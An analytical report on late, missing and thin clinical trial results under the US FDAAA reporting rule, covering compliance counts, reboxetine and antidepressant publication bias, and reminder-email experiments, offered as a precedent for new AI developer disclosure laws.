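# Late and missing clinical trial results as a precedent for mandated AI disclosure

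## The duty to publish trial results and the new duties on AI developers

Since 2007, United States law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to file a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a free public register run by the National Library of Medicine. The summary is normally due one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. Many sponsors have filed late, and some have never filed. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have recently put comparable duties on AI developers, which must publish documents about safety and training by set dates. There is hardly any record yet of how developers comply with these duties, compared with almost twenty years for the trial duty.

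### What goes wrong when results stay hidden

Doctors judge a treatment by pooling the trials they can see. If trials with good results reach the journals more often than trials with bad ones, the pooled estimate comes out too high, even when every published paper is honest. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), writing from within the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), make the case for the register in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Results filed there offset the bias in published trials and spare volunteers the risk of a trial whose question has already been answered. There is also an ethical duty to report results, because people agree to take part in trials on the understanding that others will learn something.

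Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine shows how large the distortion can get. When Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) set out to assess the drug, Pfizer refused its request for unpublished data. At least 4,600 patients had taken part in reboxetine trials, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, but IQWiG could analyse data on only about 1,600 of them, and its preliminary report drew no conclusion about benefit or harm. Pfizer handed over most of the study reports after the refusal became widely known, which IQWiG (2010) attributed to "massive public pressure".

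With the fuller data, *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding et al., 2010) pooled 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 3,033 of them (74%) had never been published. The published trials alone had overstated the drug's advantage over placebo by up to 115% and understated its harms. In the full set, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to reach remission than patients on placebo (odds ratio 1.17, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.51). Patients on reboxetine also did worse than those on SSRIs, a more common type of antidepressant.

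European regulators accepted only part of this. *Reboxetine* (2011), in the British government's bulletin for prescribers, *Drug Safety Update*, criticised the German team for dropping a valid trial from its efficacy analysis because the trial's favourable result looked like an outlier. An updated analysis that included this trial and other early ones gave an odds ratio for response of 1.47 (1.10 to 1.97), and the regulators kept their verdict that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for its approved use. Whether reboxetine works is still open to argument, but it is not in dispute that doctors had been unable to see three quarters of the patient data, a figure the bulletin repeats.

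Reboxetine was not an isolated case. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* describes a study in which Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal publications. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 3 were published as negative, and 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive. Requiring publication of the 22 would not have corrected the 11. To detect those, a reader needs a record, made before the results came in, of what the trial set out to measure.

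### The rule, step by step

The duty to file comes from section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). The Department of Health and Human Services set out the details in a 2016 regulation, the Final Rule. Its current text is in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

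The law covers only "applicable clinical trials". For drugs, these are controlled trials of FDA-regulated products in any phase except phase 1, the first small safety studies. For devices, they are controlled trials of health outcomes, excluding small feasibility studies. The trial must also have a site in the United States, test a product made there and exported for the study, or operate under an FDA permit to test an experimental product. Even a trial with a single group of patients counts as controlled if its investigators specified an outcome in advance. Universities and public bodies have the same duty as companies.

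Many studies still fall outside the duty to file results. Trials of surgical techniques, stop-smoking campaigns or talking therapies are generally exempt, according to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, whose public website tracks which sponsors have filed. Califf and colleagues report an internal FDA estimate that under 15% of the studies registered as starting between January 2017 and January 2023 were both applicable trials and subject to that duty.

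The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry must name each main outcome, with its measure and time point (for example, change in blood pressure at three months). The Turner count shows that this prior record is necessary, and the entry also lets outsiders know that a report will be due.

The deadline for reporting results runs from the primary completion date, which is the day the last participant is examined or treated for the final collection of data on the primary outcome, the main one the trial is designed to measure. The deadline still applies if the trial stops early, and continued follow-up, which may last for years, does not extend it. Results for a secondary outcome still being measured can be submitted up to a year after the last data for that outcome are collected. If the record gives only an estimated primary completion date,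 the deadline runs from the estimate, so a sponsor cannot gain time by leaving out the actual date.

Within one year of the primary completion date, the sponsor must submit tables of results to ClinicalTrials.gov, even if it has published the results in a journal. The tables must show how many participants started and finished in each group, the participants' characteristics, the result for every primary and secondary outcome, and the harms, including deaths from any cause. The sponsor must submit the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan at the same time.

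A sponsor can postpone the deadline for reporting results by certifying, before the deadline passes, that it wants FDA approval for the product or for a new use of it. If the product has never been approved, the sponsor need only intend to continue developing it and either be seeking approval or possibly seek it in the future. Results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product or after a withdrawn application has gone 210 days without resubmission. For a new use of an approved product, an FDA refusal also starts the 30 days. In every case, results are due no later than two years after the sponsor files the certificate. *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016) describes this as up to three years after primary completion, which is true only for a sponsor that files just before the original deadline.

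Two other exceptions are rarer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the library's parent body, can extend a deadline for good cause. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), lists examples of what NIH considers good cause, including a natural disaster at a trial site, the death or long illness of key staff, and the risk that early disclosure would bias data still being collected. A full waiver requires extraordinary circumstances, and the department must explain each waiver to Congress.

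Software catches blank or malformed fields before the sponsor can submit results. Staff at the National Library of Medicine then read the submission for apparent errors, gaps and contradictions. One example from Zarin and colleagues is a mean participant age of 624 years. The library's slides, *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019), separate "major" issues, which the sponsor must address, from "advisory" ones, which it may ignore. The sponsor has 25 days to respond.

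The library must post results within 30 days of receiving them. Until the Final Rule, it held back any submission that had not passed the check, so a sponsor that was slow to fix its errors could keep its results off the site. Since 1 January 2020, the library has posted results on time whether or not the check is finished, with a prominent note and comments showing where the problems are (Elliott, Fine and colleagues, 2020, *ClinicalTrials.gov*). The new procedure covers trials that began on or after 18 January 2017.

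As a hypothetical example of how the dates fit together, a company tests a migraine drug, not yet approved for any use, at two American hospitals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2020 | The first participant enrols. The company has until 24 March to register. |
| 16 March 2020 | The company registers the trial and names its primary outcome: change in pain score after 12 weeks. |
| 14 June 2022 | The last participant gives a 12-week pain score. This is the primary completion date, so results are due on 14 June 2023. |
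| 14 December 2022 | Long-term follow-up ends. The deadline for the primary outcome does not move. |
| 1 June 2023 | The company files a delay certificate. The latest possible deadline is now 1 June 2025. |
| 10 September 2024 | The FDA approves the drug. Results are due 30 days later, on 10 October. |
| 4 October 2024 | The company submits its results. The library has until 3 November to post them. |
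| 1 November 2024 | A reviewer notices that the pain scale has no stated minimum or maximum. The library posts the results with a warning note, and the company has until 26 November to respond. |
| 20 November 2024 | The company adds the missing range. Once the entry passes a second review, the library posts it without the note and keeps the old version in its archive. |

The public waited more than 28 months for the main result, and nobody broke the law.

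### From the 2007 Act to the first due dates

The register opened in 2000, mainly to help patients find trials they could join. FDAAA took effect on 27 September 2007 and added results to it. Zarin and colleagues note that no public database of trial results in structured tables existed at the time. Congress left much of the wording for the department to settle by regulation. The department proposed a rule in November 2014, received nearly 900 comments, and released the final version in September 2016. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017, and *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, an archived page from the register, gives 18 April 2017 as the date from which sponsors had to comply.

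In the meantime, the law was in force but hard to apply. For example, sponsors could not always tell whether a single-group trial counted as controlled, and outsiders had even less information. The Final Rule settled such questions with a checklist based on fields in the public record. The 2007 Act had required results only for products with at least one FDA approval, so a company could drop a failed drug without reporting its trial results. The Final Rule also extended the requirement to trials of unapproved products with a primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017.

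The first reports under the new rule fell due a year after that date. The tracker's front page, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, describes January 2018 as when the law "effectively came into force", more than ten years after it took effect on paper. Zarin and colleagues blamed the low compliance of those years partly on ambiguous wording. If they were right, reporting should have improved once the wording was clear. Enforcement is still under way. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two new letters from the FDA in October 2026.

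### The question for AI developers

AI developers now have legal deadlines too. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, roughly one trained with the largest amounts of computing power. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. New York and Illinois have also passed disclosure laws. All of these laws rest on the same assumption as FDAAA, that a legal deadline will get a document out of an organisation that might prefer not to write it. Does a deadline produce the document, on time and with useful content?

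A sponsor or developer can fail in three ways, and counts that lump them together mislead.

A report is *late* if it arrives after the legal deadline. A slow report can still be on time, as the migraine trial shows. Outsiders often cannot work out the deadline because the register does not publish which kind of delay certificate a sponsor holds. The Bennett Institute therefore assumes that every certificate gives the full two extra years. If the migraine company had filed in January 2025, its report would have been legally three months late, but the institute would have counted it as on time.

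A report is *missing* if the sponsor has not filed it by the date of the count. Some missing reports are filed later and become late ones, so the date matters. A report also counts as missing if the trial's results appeared only in a journal. The Bennett Institute defends this rule, arguing that journal articles are less complete, particularly about harms. Sponsors can also cancel a submission before the quality check ends, which makes the trial overdue again. Reports owed on unregistered trials are the hardest to find because they never enter the count.

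A report is *thin* if it exists but contains too little to use. The library's slides include a made-up example in which 29 patients are sorted into groups labelled 0, 1 and 2, with no explanation of whether 2 is better or worse than 0. Before 2020, the public would have seen no results from such a trial until the sponsor fixed the table, so a thin report looked like a missing one. Now the report appears with its defects marked. But the reviewers look only for errors of this sort. They do not judge whether the results are scientifically valid or relevant, so a trial that measured the wrong thing can still pass.

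## Registry studies: how many trials report on time, late or never

Most of what outsiders know about late and missing results comes from counting entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, which anyone can download in full. Researchers identify the trials the law covers, work out when each one's results were due, and check whether and when they were posted. They then calculate the share of trials that reported on time, late or never. Studies rarely dispute the numerator and disagree mainly over which trials belong in the denominator.

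### Choosing the trials to count

The library knows which trials the law covers, but according to the Bennett Institute it does not publish this, so researchers have to infer coverage from other fields on each record. A wrong inference can greatly change the measured reporting rate. Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015), in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials*, looked up 243 trials of five best-selling antibody drugs. Only 73 (30%) had results on the register, but some of the 243 had ended before the 2007 Act, and many of the later ones fell outside it. Of the 57 trials that the researchers judged to be covered, 40 (70%) had results.

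The gap is even wider in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025), which followed 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. More than half (54%) had no results on the register. Yet the law required results from only 92 of the 1,091, and only two of those 92 were overdue with a California university as the responsible sponsor. The 54% is measured against the ethical duty to report, which applies to every trial with volunteers, and the two overdue trials are measured against the legal duty.

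### Early counts, before the Final Rule

Before 2017 the public record lacked some of the fields needed to tell whether the law covered a trial, so the first counts relied on approximations. In *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012) judged that the law covered 738 of the 5,642 registered trials that had finished in 2009, because these had a site in the United States, were in phase 2 or later and tested a product that the FDA had already approved. Sponsors had filed results for 163 of the 738 (22%) within a year, the legal deadline. They had filed within a year for 76 of 727 trials (10%) that the law did not cover. The difference was probably real (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 15.5 percentage points).

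Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, asked the FDA to explain. The agency denied that sponsors were flouting the rules (Hawkes, 2012, *FDA disagrees with BMJ study that found clinical trials were not being reported*). According to Marin dos Santos and Atallah, it suggested that flaws in the study's method had biased the result. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who later ran the most thorough count, partly agreed with the FDA. They wrote in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that the 2012 study had "understandably but incorrectly" included trials that the law did not cover.

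*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) used an algorithm, built with advice from the National Library of Medicine, to identify 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were highly likely to be covered by the reporting law. Sponsors had filed results for 13.4% within 12 months of the trial ending, and for 38.3% by 27 September 2013. The second figure includes trials that had much less than five years to report, since those that ended in August 2012 had only 13 months before the cutoff. People often quote it as the share reported "within five years", and the press release *Clinical Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public* (Duke Health, 2015) also speaks of reporting "at five years", but five years was the length of the study.

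The same press release gives on-time rates of 17% for industry-funded trials, 8.1% for NIH-funded trials and 5.7% for trials with other academic or government funding. This comparison is unfair to industry. When Anderson and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that 45% of the industry-funded trials had not been required to report, against 6% of the NIH trials and 9% of the others, probably because companies test many unapproved drugs, for which the rules at the time did not require results. If the sample was representative, 55 of every 100 industry trials had to report, and at most 17 of those did so on time, or 31%. The rate would be lower if some of the on-time reports came from trials that did not have to report. The same correction raises the NIH rate only from 8.1% to at most 8.6%.

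### The first count under the Final Rule

DeVito and colleagues could use the Final Rule's own criteria. They downloaded the register at least 15 times a month from March 2018 and ran their main count on 16 September 2019. The table shows how they narrowed the whole register to the trials relevant to their count.

| Step | Trials |
|---|---|
| On the register | 316,342 |
| Not covered by the law | −294,817 |
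| Covered, but results not yet due | −16,650 |
| Past one year, but with a delay certificate | −666 |
| Due to report | 4,209 |

They dropped trials whose records left it unclear whether results were due, and trials whose coverage depended on information that the library keeps confidential, such as whether a trial is part of an application to market a drug. When a date had no day of the month, they assumed the latest possible deadline. These choices favor sponsors, so the true number of breaches is probably higher than the reported number.

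Leaving out sponsors with valid certificates, by contrast, lowers the on-time rate, because those sponsors are obeying the law. Counting all 666 certificate holders as compliant would have raised the rate from the published 41% to 49% (2,388 of 4,875).

Sponsors reported results within the one-year deadline for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due (40.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.4% to 42.2%). By the day of the count, they had reported results for 2,686 (63.8%), which means that 964 trials (23%) had reported late and 1,523 (36%) had no results at all.

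The median delay from primary completion to filing was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. The team calculated it with the Kaplan–Meier method from survival analysis, which keeps unreported trials in the calculation as still waiting. Using only the filed reports would have understated the delay by leaving out the slowest trials.

The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018, six months after the first reports fell due. NIH leaders had expected the new rule to bring "rapid increases" in the share of trials registered and reported, according to the University of Oxford (2020) announcement of the study. Most sponsors still missed the deadline after the ambiguous wording that Zarin and colleagues had partly blamed was gone, so ambiguity cannot have been the main obstacle, though it may have been one of several. The earlier studies included too many trials in the denominator, so we cannot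 tell from these figures how much of the rise from 13% or 22% to 41% is real.

A separate *Science* (2020) investigation of more than 4,700 trials whose results were due at about the same time found that reporting by most large drug companies and some universities had improved sharply, while many other sponsors, including the NIH, lagged. Compliance was also low in Europe, where half of medicine trials were in breach of a newer EU transparency law, according to a study cited by Till Bruckner of the campaign group TranspariMED (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

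### How the answer moves with the counting day

If 100 trials were due on the same day and their sponsors behaved like those in the 2019 count, 41 would report by the deadline and 59 would not. Some of the 59 would report over the following months, but the number reported on time would still be 41.

A real count includes trials of all ages, and the mix gets older over time. Suppose 100 trials fall due every January, and each time sponsors file 40 reports by the deadline, 20 more during the next year and 10 in the year after that. On the day after the first deadline, 40% of due trials have results. A year later the first batch has 60 reports and the second has 40, so the share is 100 of 200, or 50%. After another year it is 170 of 300, or 57%. The ever-reported rate has risen by 17 points even though sponsors' reporting habits have not changed.

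*Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* (DeVito and Goldacre, 2021) repeated the earlier count on 18 January 2021, when the number of due trials had doubled. *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007 on Clinical Trial Reporting Compliance* (Long and Fox), a conference poster from the consultancy Envision Pharma Group, used data that DeVito supplied on trials due by September 2022.

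| Count | Trials due | On time | Late | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 40.9% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| January 2021, DeVito and Goldacre | 8,863 | 39.5% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| October 2022, Long and Fox | 13,914 | 41.5% | 32.0% | 26.5% |

The share of trials with missing results fell by almost ten percentage points in three years, and nearly all of those trials moved into the late category. An ageing mix of trials would produce that shift by itself. The on-time rate, which ageing cannot improve, stayed at about 40%, and the median delay rose from 424 to 480 days.

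Both of the later sources give percentages that are easy to misread. The poster's 56.5% is the on-time share of the 10,226 reports filed. Its 5,774 on-time reports are 41.5% of the trials due. Malički and colleagues describe 78% of trials (20,039 of 25,691) as reported "within 1 year", citing the Bennett Institute's tracker for April 2025, but that figure probably includes late reports. The tracker counts late reports as reported, and 78% fits much better as the next point in the ever-reported series (64%, 69%, 73.5%). As an on-time rate, it would mean a near doubling since 2022. About 22% of due trials were therefore probably missing results in April 2025, and the on-time rate for that month is unknown.

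### Which sponsors report

In the 2019 count, companies filed on time for 50% of their due trials, against 34% for non-industry sponsors such as universities and hospitals, and 31% for US government bodies. DeVito and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 3.08 (95% confidence interval 2.52 to 3.77) between industry and non-industry sponsors. Odds here are the number of trials reported on time for each one that was not, so the ratio does not mean that companies were three times as likely to be on time. The raw odds are 1 for companies and about 0.52 for non-industry sponsors, a ratio of about 1.9. The ratio rises to 3.08 when the statistical model adjusts for differences in phase, location, sponsor size and several other respects.

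Size made more difference than sector. The sponsors with the most registered trials were on time for 66% and those with the fewest for 21% (odds ratio 11.84). The 2021 count has the same climb in four steps:

| Trials the sponsor has registered | On time |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 19.4% |
| 12 to 220 | 29.7% |
| 221 to 987 | 47.2% |
| 988 to 3,341 | 66.5% |

In the same count, sponsors reported on time for 49% of late-phase drug trials but only 33% of trials with no phase, which are mostly device trials.

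Long and Fox give the raw numbers by type of sponsor, from which the three outcomes follow.

| Sponsor | Trials due | On time | Late | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 5,889 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| NIH | 405 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Other US government | 179 | 21% | 31% | 48% |
| Universities, individuals and others | 7,441 | 36% | 37% | 27% |

Companies reported on time far more often than universities, but by late 2022 the two groups had the same share of trials with no results at all, because universities later reported a larger share of their overdue trials. Of the trials that missed the deadline, companies had since reported 47% and universities and similar sponsors 58%. DeVito and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that companies file in a rush as the due date approaches, and that overdue company trials are more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

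The NIH had eventually reported 97% of its own trials, by far the highest rate in the table, but it filed more than half of them late, which left its on-time rate unremarkable. The data therefore support both the critics who called its record lacklustre in 2020 and anyone who would defend it by pointing to the 97%.

The last row combines very different bodies, and some of its universities do much better than the average. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, found that the share of trials with unreported results at the universities it follows fell from 30% in 2019 to 7% in 2021 (CenterWatch, *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*). The number of institutions with results for at least 80% of their trials rose from 16 to 36.

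### The FDA's 29.6% and other recent counts

For years the best figures came from outside the government. Then *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results* (FDA, 2026) reported that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting requirement had no results on the register. The agency counted only trials past their deadline, so the figure is an estimate of the share of due results that are missing. It treats a trial that reported three years late as having reported.

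The FDA did not give the total number of trials, the on-time rate, the split between companies and universities, or the date of the count. It also did not say whether the analysis included trials from before 2017, when reporting was worse. The press release was about reminders the agency had sent concerning more than 3,000 trials, and it is unclear whether these were all of the 29.6% that lacked results. If they were, the FDA had looked at only about 10,000 trials, well under half of the 25,691 that the tracker listed a year earlier. If the FDA's total was as large as the tracker's, about 7,600 trials lacked results, and the agency sent reminders about fewer than half of them.

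It is also unclear why the FDA's missing share, 29.6%, is higher than the tracker's 22%. The trade publisher Citeline thought the criteria for the reminders included trials that had valid delay certificates or whose results were still in the library's quality check. If Citeline is right and the FDA used the same criteria for its percentage, 29.6% is too high. Both counts suggest that between a fifth and a third of covered trials past their deadline have no results on the register.

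George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, described two 2025 studies in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. One, which he co-wrote, found that reporting improved after the Final Rule, most of all in NIH-funded trials, but that many trials still did not comply. The other compared sponsors on a wider set of trials, including some that the law does not cover, and found that large companies generally did better than academic medical centres. Both studies agree in direction with the Oxford counts.

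Studies of single diseases are less reliable. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues, 2025) applied the 2015 algorithm to trials in an aggressive brain cancer, but before counting it removed every trial that had no results. Of the 255 trials left, it found that 13% had reported within 12 months and 82.7% within five years, and the other 44 reported later. The 82.7% is therefore a share of only the trials that reported, and it cannot be compared with the 38.3% from 2015.

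The same filter makes one of their comparisons over time unreliable. They found that five-year reporting rose from 73.6% for trials before 2017 to 95.3% afterwards, and they credit the Final Rule. But they collected their data in May 2024, so any trial that ended after May 2019 and had results by then had necessarily reported within five years. The rate would have risen with or without a new rule. Their on-time rates, 10.1% before and 16.8% after, did not differ significantly. The study is more useful on timing. It found that 35% of the trials reported in their second year, many just after the deadline, which suggests sponsors were aiming for the date and missing it.

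The most favorable recent figures cover studies that companies promise the FDA, or that the FDA requires, when it approves a drug. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that sponsors had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs, and that most of the results were public. The count includes results published in a journal as well as those on the register, so it is an easier test than FDAAA's. It also covers only approved drugs, whose makers are still dealing with the regulator.

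### What the filed reports contain

A count of filed reports treats a full report and a nearly useless one as equal. Some studies have looked at the records themselves.

A trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan let a reader check whether the trial did what it set out to do. DeVito and Goldacre found these documents, or a declaration that the trial had no analysis plan, for 5,401 of the 5,449 due trials with posted results (99.1%). Only 107 of the 3,414 due trials without posted results (3.1%) had any such document. A reader who wants to know what an unreported trial planned to measure therefore usually has only its registration entry.

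Some trials are also registered late. Sponsors registered 88.4% of 27,645 covered trials within the 21 days the law allows. The rest were registered a median of 111 days late, and a quarter of those were almost a year late or more. An entry written a year into a trial is weak evidence of what the investigators first planned to measure.

Sponsors must also confirm at least once a year that each trial's record is accurate. They had done so for 75.6% of the 16,709 trials subject to this rule, and the overdue confirmations were a median of 275 days late. Small sponsors did worst on this, as they did on filing results. Sponsors had requested 66% of 1,354 delay certificates before the original deadline, and the rest a median of 72 days after it. The 49% estimate above counts every certificate holder as compliant, which these late requests make harder to justify.

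Outdated records also distort the counts. The due date depends on the completion date that the sponsor entered, and sponsors do not always keep it up to date. In the 2019 data, 27 trials had filed results before their stated completion date. DeVito and colleagues do not see this as a legal problem, because a sponsor is liable on the basis of the record even when it is wrong. It is a bigger problem for studies that search for trials marked "completed". As *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* points out, such a search will miss finished trials whose status was never updated. The Bennett Institute's tracker avoids this by ignoring the status field, except for trials withdrawn before anyone enrolled.

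When a trial has both a register entry and a journal article, the two often differ. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020) examined phase 3 trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result on the register differed from the article. Because one discrepancy was enough to count a trial, the figure gives little indication of how serious the differences were. It also doesn't show which version was right.

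Other comparisons favour the register. DeVito and colleagues cite three earlier studies, one of them confined to serious harms, as evidence that results on ClinicalTrials.gov are generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than those in journal articles. The register is often the only place where results appear, so even a thin entry may be the fullest public account of a trial. Results also tend to appear there sooner. According to Bruckner, a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Comparison of Availability of Trial Results in ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed*, found that the median time from primary completion to results was 18.8 months on the register and 25.6 months in PubMed, the main index of medical articles.

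### What a count cannot establish

Results missing from the register are sometimes published in a journal. Of the 57 covered antibody trials, 17 had no results on the register, but 14 of those had a journal article, leaving only three (5%) with no results published anywhere. Another six had results on the register but no article. The sample is small and covers only five popular drugs, and it probably overstates how often results are published, since journals want to print trials of best-sellers. Malički and colleagues found that 81% of the California trials had published results of some kind within five years, though this again includes many trials that the law did not cover.

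The counts also cannot separate the effect of the law from the habits of the sponsors who come under it.

The largest gap in these counts is that they don't show why results are missing. The 29.6% covers missing reports from companies, universities and public bodies, and nobody can tell from a missing report whether the result was unfavourable. When the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the figure, he said that "companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". That may be true of some companies, but showing it requires knowing what the missing trials found. Turner and colleagues could find this out for antidepressants because the FDA's own reviews contained the results. No such second record exists for most of the trials in the Oxford counts.

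DeVito and colleagues offer a different explanation in their abstract, that poor compliance is "likely to reflect lack of enforcement by regulators". This is a reasonable guess, but their data can't test it because enforcement did not vary. By their account, the FDA had not yet enforced the rule at all.

The data are weak evidence about motive. Sponsors with fewer than a dozen trials reported on time 19% of the time, compared with 66% for the largest sponsors. A shortage of staff who know the rules would explain that gap more easily than an effort to hide bad results. The NIH filed more than half of its reports late but almost none are missing, which also looks more like slowness than concealment. The industry pattern is harder to interpret. A company that files most of its reports just before the deadline evidently has a working system, so the trials it leaves unreported for years could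 be the ones it would rather not discuss. They could also be trials of abandoned products whose teams have moved on, or of firms that have closed.

The anaesthesia study cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues as showing that some investigators purposely left finished trials marked as ongoing to avoid disclosing results. But an unchanged status on the register is not enough to tell whether an investigator was avoiding disclosure or had, for example, forgotten the password.

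## Experiments and before-and-after comparisons: what raised reporting

Register entries show how many sponsors report, but not what would make more of them report. By early 2018 the United States had the law, the clearer Final Rule and a public tracker, yet the share of results reported on time stayed near 40% for at least four years. Several research teams have run experiments on how to raise reporting, nearly all of them using emails. But the largest gains followed public and parliamentary pressure in Europe, a compliance programme at Johns Hopkins University, and a rule that medical journals adopted in 2005. None of these was an experiment, so each gain has other possible explanations.

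### Reminder emails

The simplest remedy is a reminder, which Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*. From 379 completed trials that appeared to be in breach of FDAAA, they chose 190 at random and emailed the people responsible for them, but sent nothing for the other 189. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, all were phase 4 trials, which study products already on the market, and all had a site in the United States. The email was presented as a survey. It stated that the primary completion date was more than a year past, asked why the recipients had not posted results, and mentioned the legal duty to do so and the possible penalties.

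Three months later, 36 of the 190 trials in the email group (19%) had results on the register, against 24 of the 189 in the comparison group (13%). This was the study's planned main comparison, and the difference could be due to chance (relative risk 1.5, 95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.4). At six months the figures were 46 (24%) and 27 (14%), a difference that is harder to attribute to chance (relative risk 1.7, 1.1 to 2.6). The six-month difference amounts to about one extra report for every ten emails, but the sample was small, and the results are also consistent with anything from 6 to 49 emails per extra report.

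Some of the reports in both groups had nothing to do with the emails. When the researchers removed 48 trials that they had included by mistake (26 emailed and 22 not), the relative risk at six months rose from 1.7 to 4.1. The published ratios can be reproduced by assuming that all 48 had results on the register within three months. Their sponsors had probably filed before the emails went out and were waiting for the library's check. Without those 48, 20 of 164 emailed trials (12%) reported within six months, against 5 of 167 (3%) that were not emailed. The gain is much the same, at 9 percentage points or one extra report for every 11 emails, but the baseline is far lower. Sponsors who had already missed the deadline hardly ever reported in the next six months without an email, and seven in eight of those who got one did not report either.

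The FDA's 2026 reminders covered more than 3,000 trials. If they worked as well as these emails, they would bring in about 280 additional reports within six months. A letter from an agency that can impose fines may be more effective than a survey from researchers.

Bieselt's master's thesis, *Nudging in der Registrierung klinischer Studien* (2023), tested emails at an earlier step, registration. Researchers who start an entry on the German Clinical Trials Register do not always finish it, and the public cannot see the drafts. In June 2023 Bieselt, who works at Germany's federal drug institute, randomly assigned 756 stalled drafts to three groups. Researchers with drafts in the first group got an email about the consequences of not registering. Those in the second group got an email meant to encourage them, which gave the number of days the draft had been open and offered ready-made replies,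 one asking for help and one asking the register to delete the draft. The third group got no email.

Five weeks later, researchers had completed 53 of the 503 drafts in the two emailed groups (10.5%) and 10 of the 253 in the group that received no email (4.0%), or one extra registration for every 15 emails. After ten weeks the counts were 65 (12.9%) and 19 (7.5%), or one extra registration for every 18 emails. The gap shrank because the group without emails was catching up, so the emails may have brought forward some registrations that would have happened anyway. Bieselt planned further counts at six and twelve months.

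The extra registrations also came too late to serve their main purpose, which is to record a trial's plan in advance. Of the 53 registrations in the group that received emails, 36 came after the trial had enrolled its first participant, compared with 2 of the 10 in the group without emails. The emails made no measurable difference to registration before enrolment, which was about 3% in both groups (17 of 503 with emails and 8 of 253 without).

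The wording made little difference to registrations. Recipients completed 9.2% of drafts after the email about consequences and 11.9% after the encouraging one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bieselt cites a review of more than 40 randomised trials on tax compliance, in which warnings worked slightly better than other messages, but the effects were small and unlikely to last. The encouraging email did draw more replies (37 against 6) and led to more deletions of duplicate or abandoned drafts (23 against 8), which makes the register tidier for its staff.

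The American Economic Association runs a register of randomised trials in economics, but no law like FDAAA requires researchers to report results there. Cavanagh, Kopper and Vilhuber (2025), in *Improving Results Reporting in RCT Registries*, sent up to four emails to the researchers behind 4,481 entries whose results fields were at least partly empty. Some got a version of the standard reminder, some got a list of the fields still empty, and some got the chance of a lottery prize if they filled in everything. Two thirds of those who got the standard version opened it, and a tenth went on to the page where they could update the entry. The list of empty fields raised the share of entries with all key fields complete from 0.1% to 1.2%, but none of the results for the main hypotheses remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The lottery did no better than the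 standard reminder. Every group got some kind of email, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the standard reminder itself.

Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, examined economics trials registered eight or nine years earlier and found public results for 42% of the registered hypotheses. They then varied how much work trial authors had to do to report their results. One group got an email with an empty results form. A second group got the form already filled in with whatever the team had found, so they only had to correct it and complete the gaps. A third group got the filled-in form and an offer of 30 hours of an assistant's time or $1,500. A control group got nothing.

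The empty form did not make more results available. The filled-in form raised the share of hypotheses with public results by about 6 percentage points, and offering help as well did not raise it further. Only six teams used the assistants, and no team took the money.

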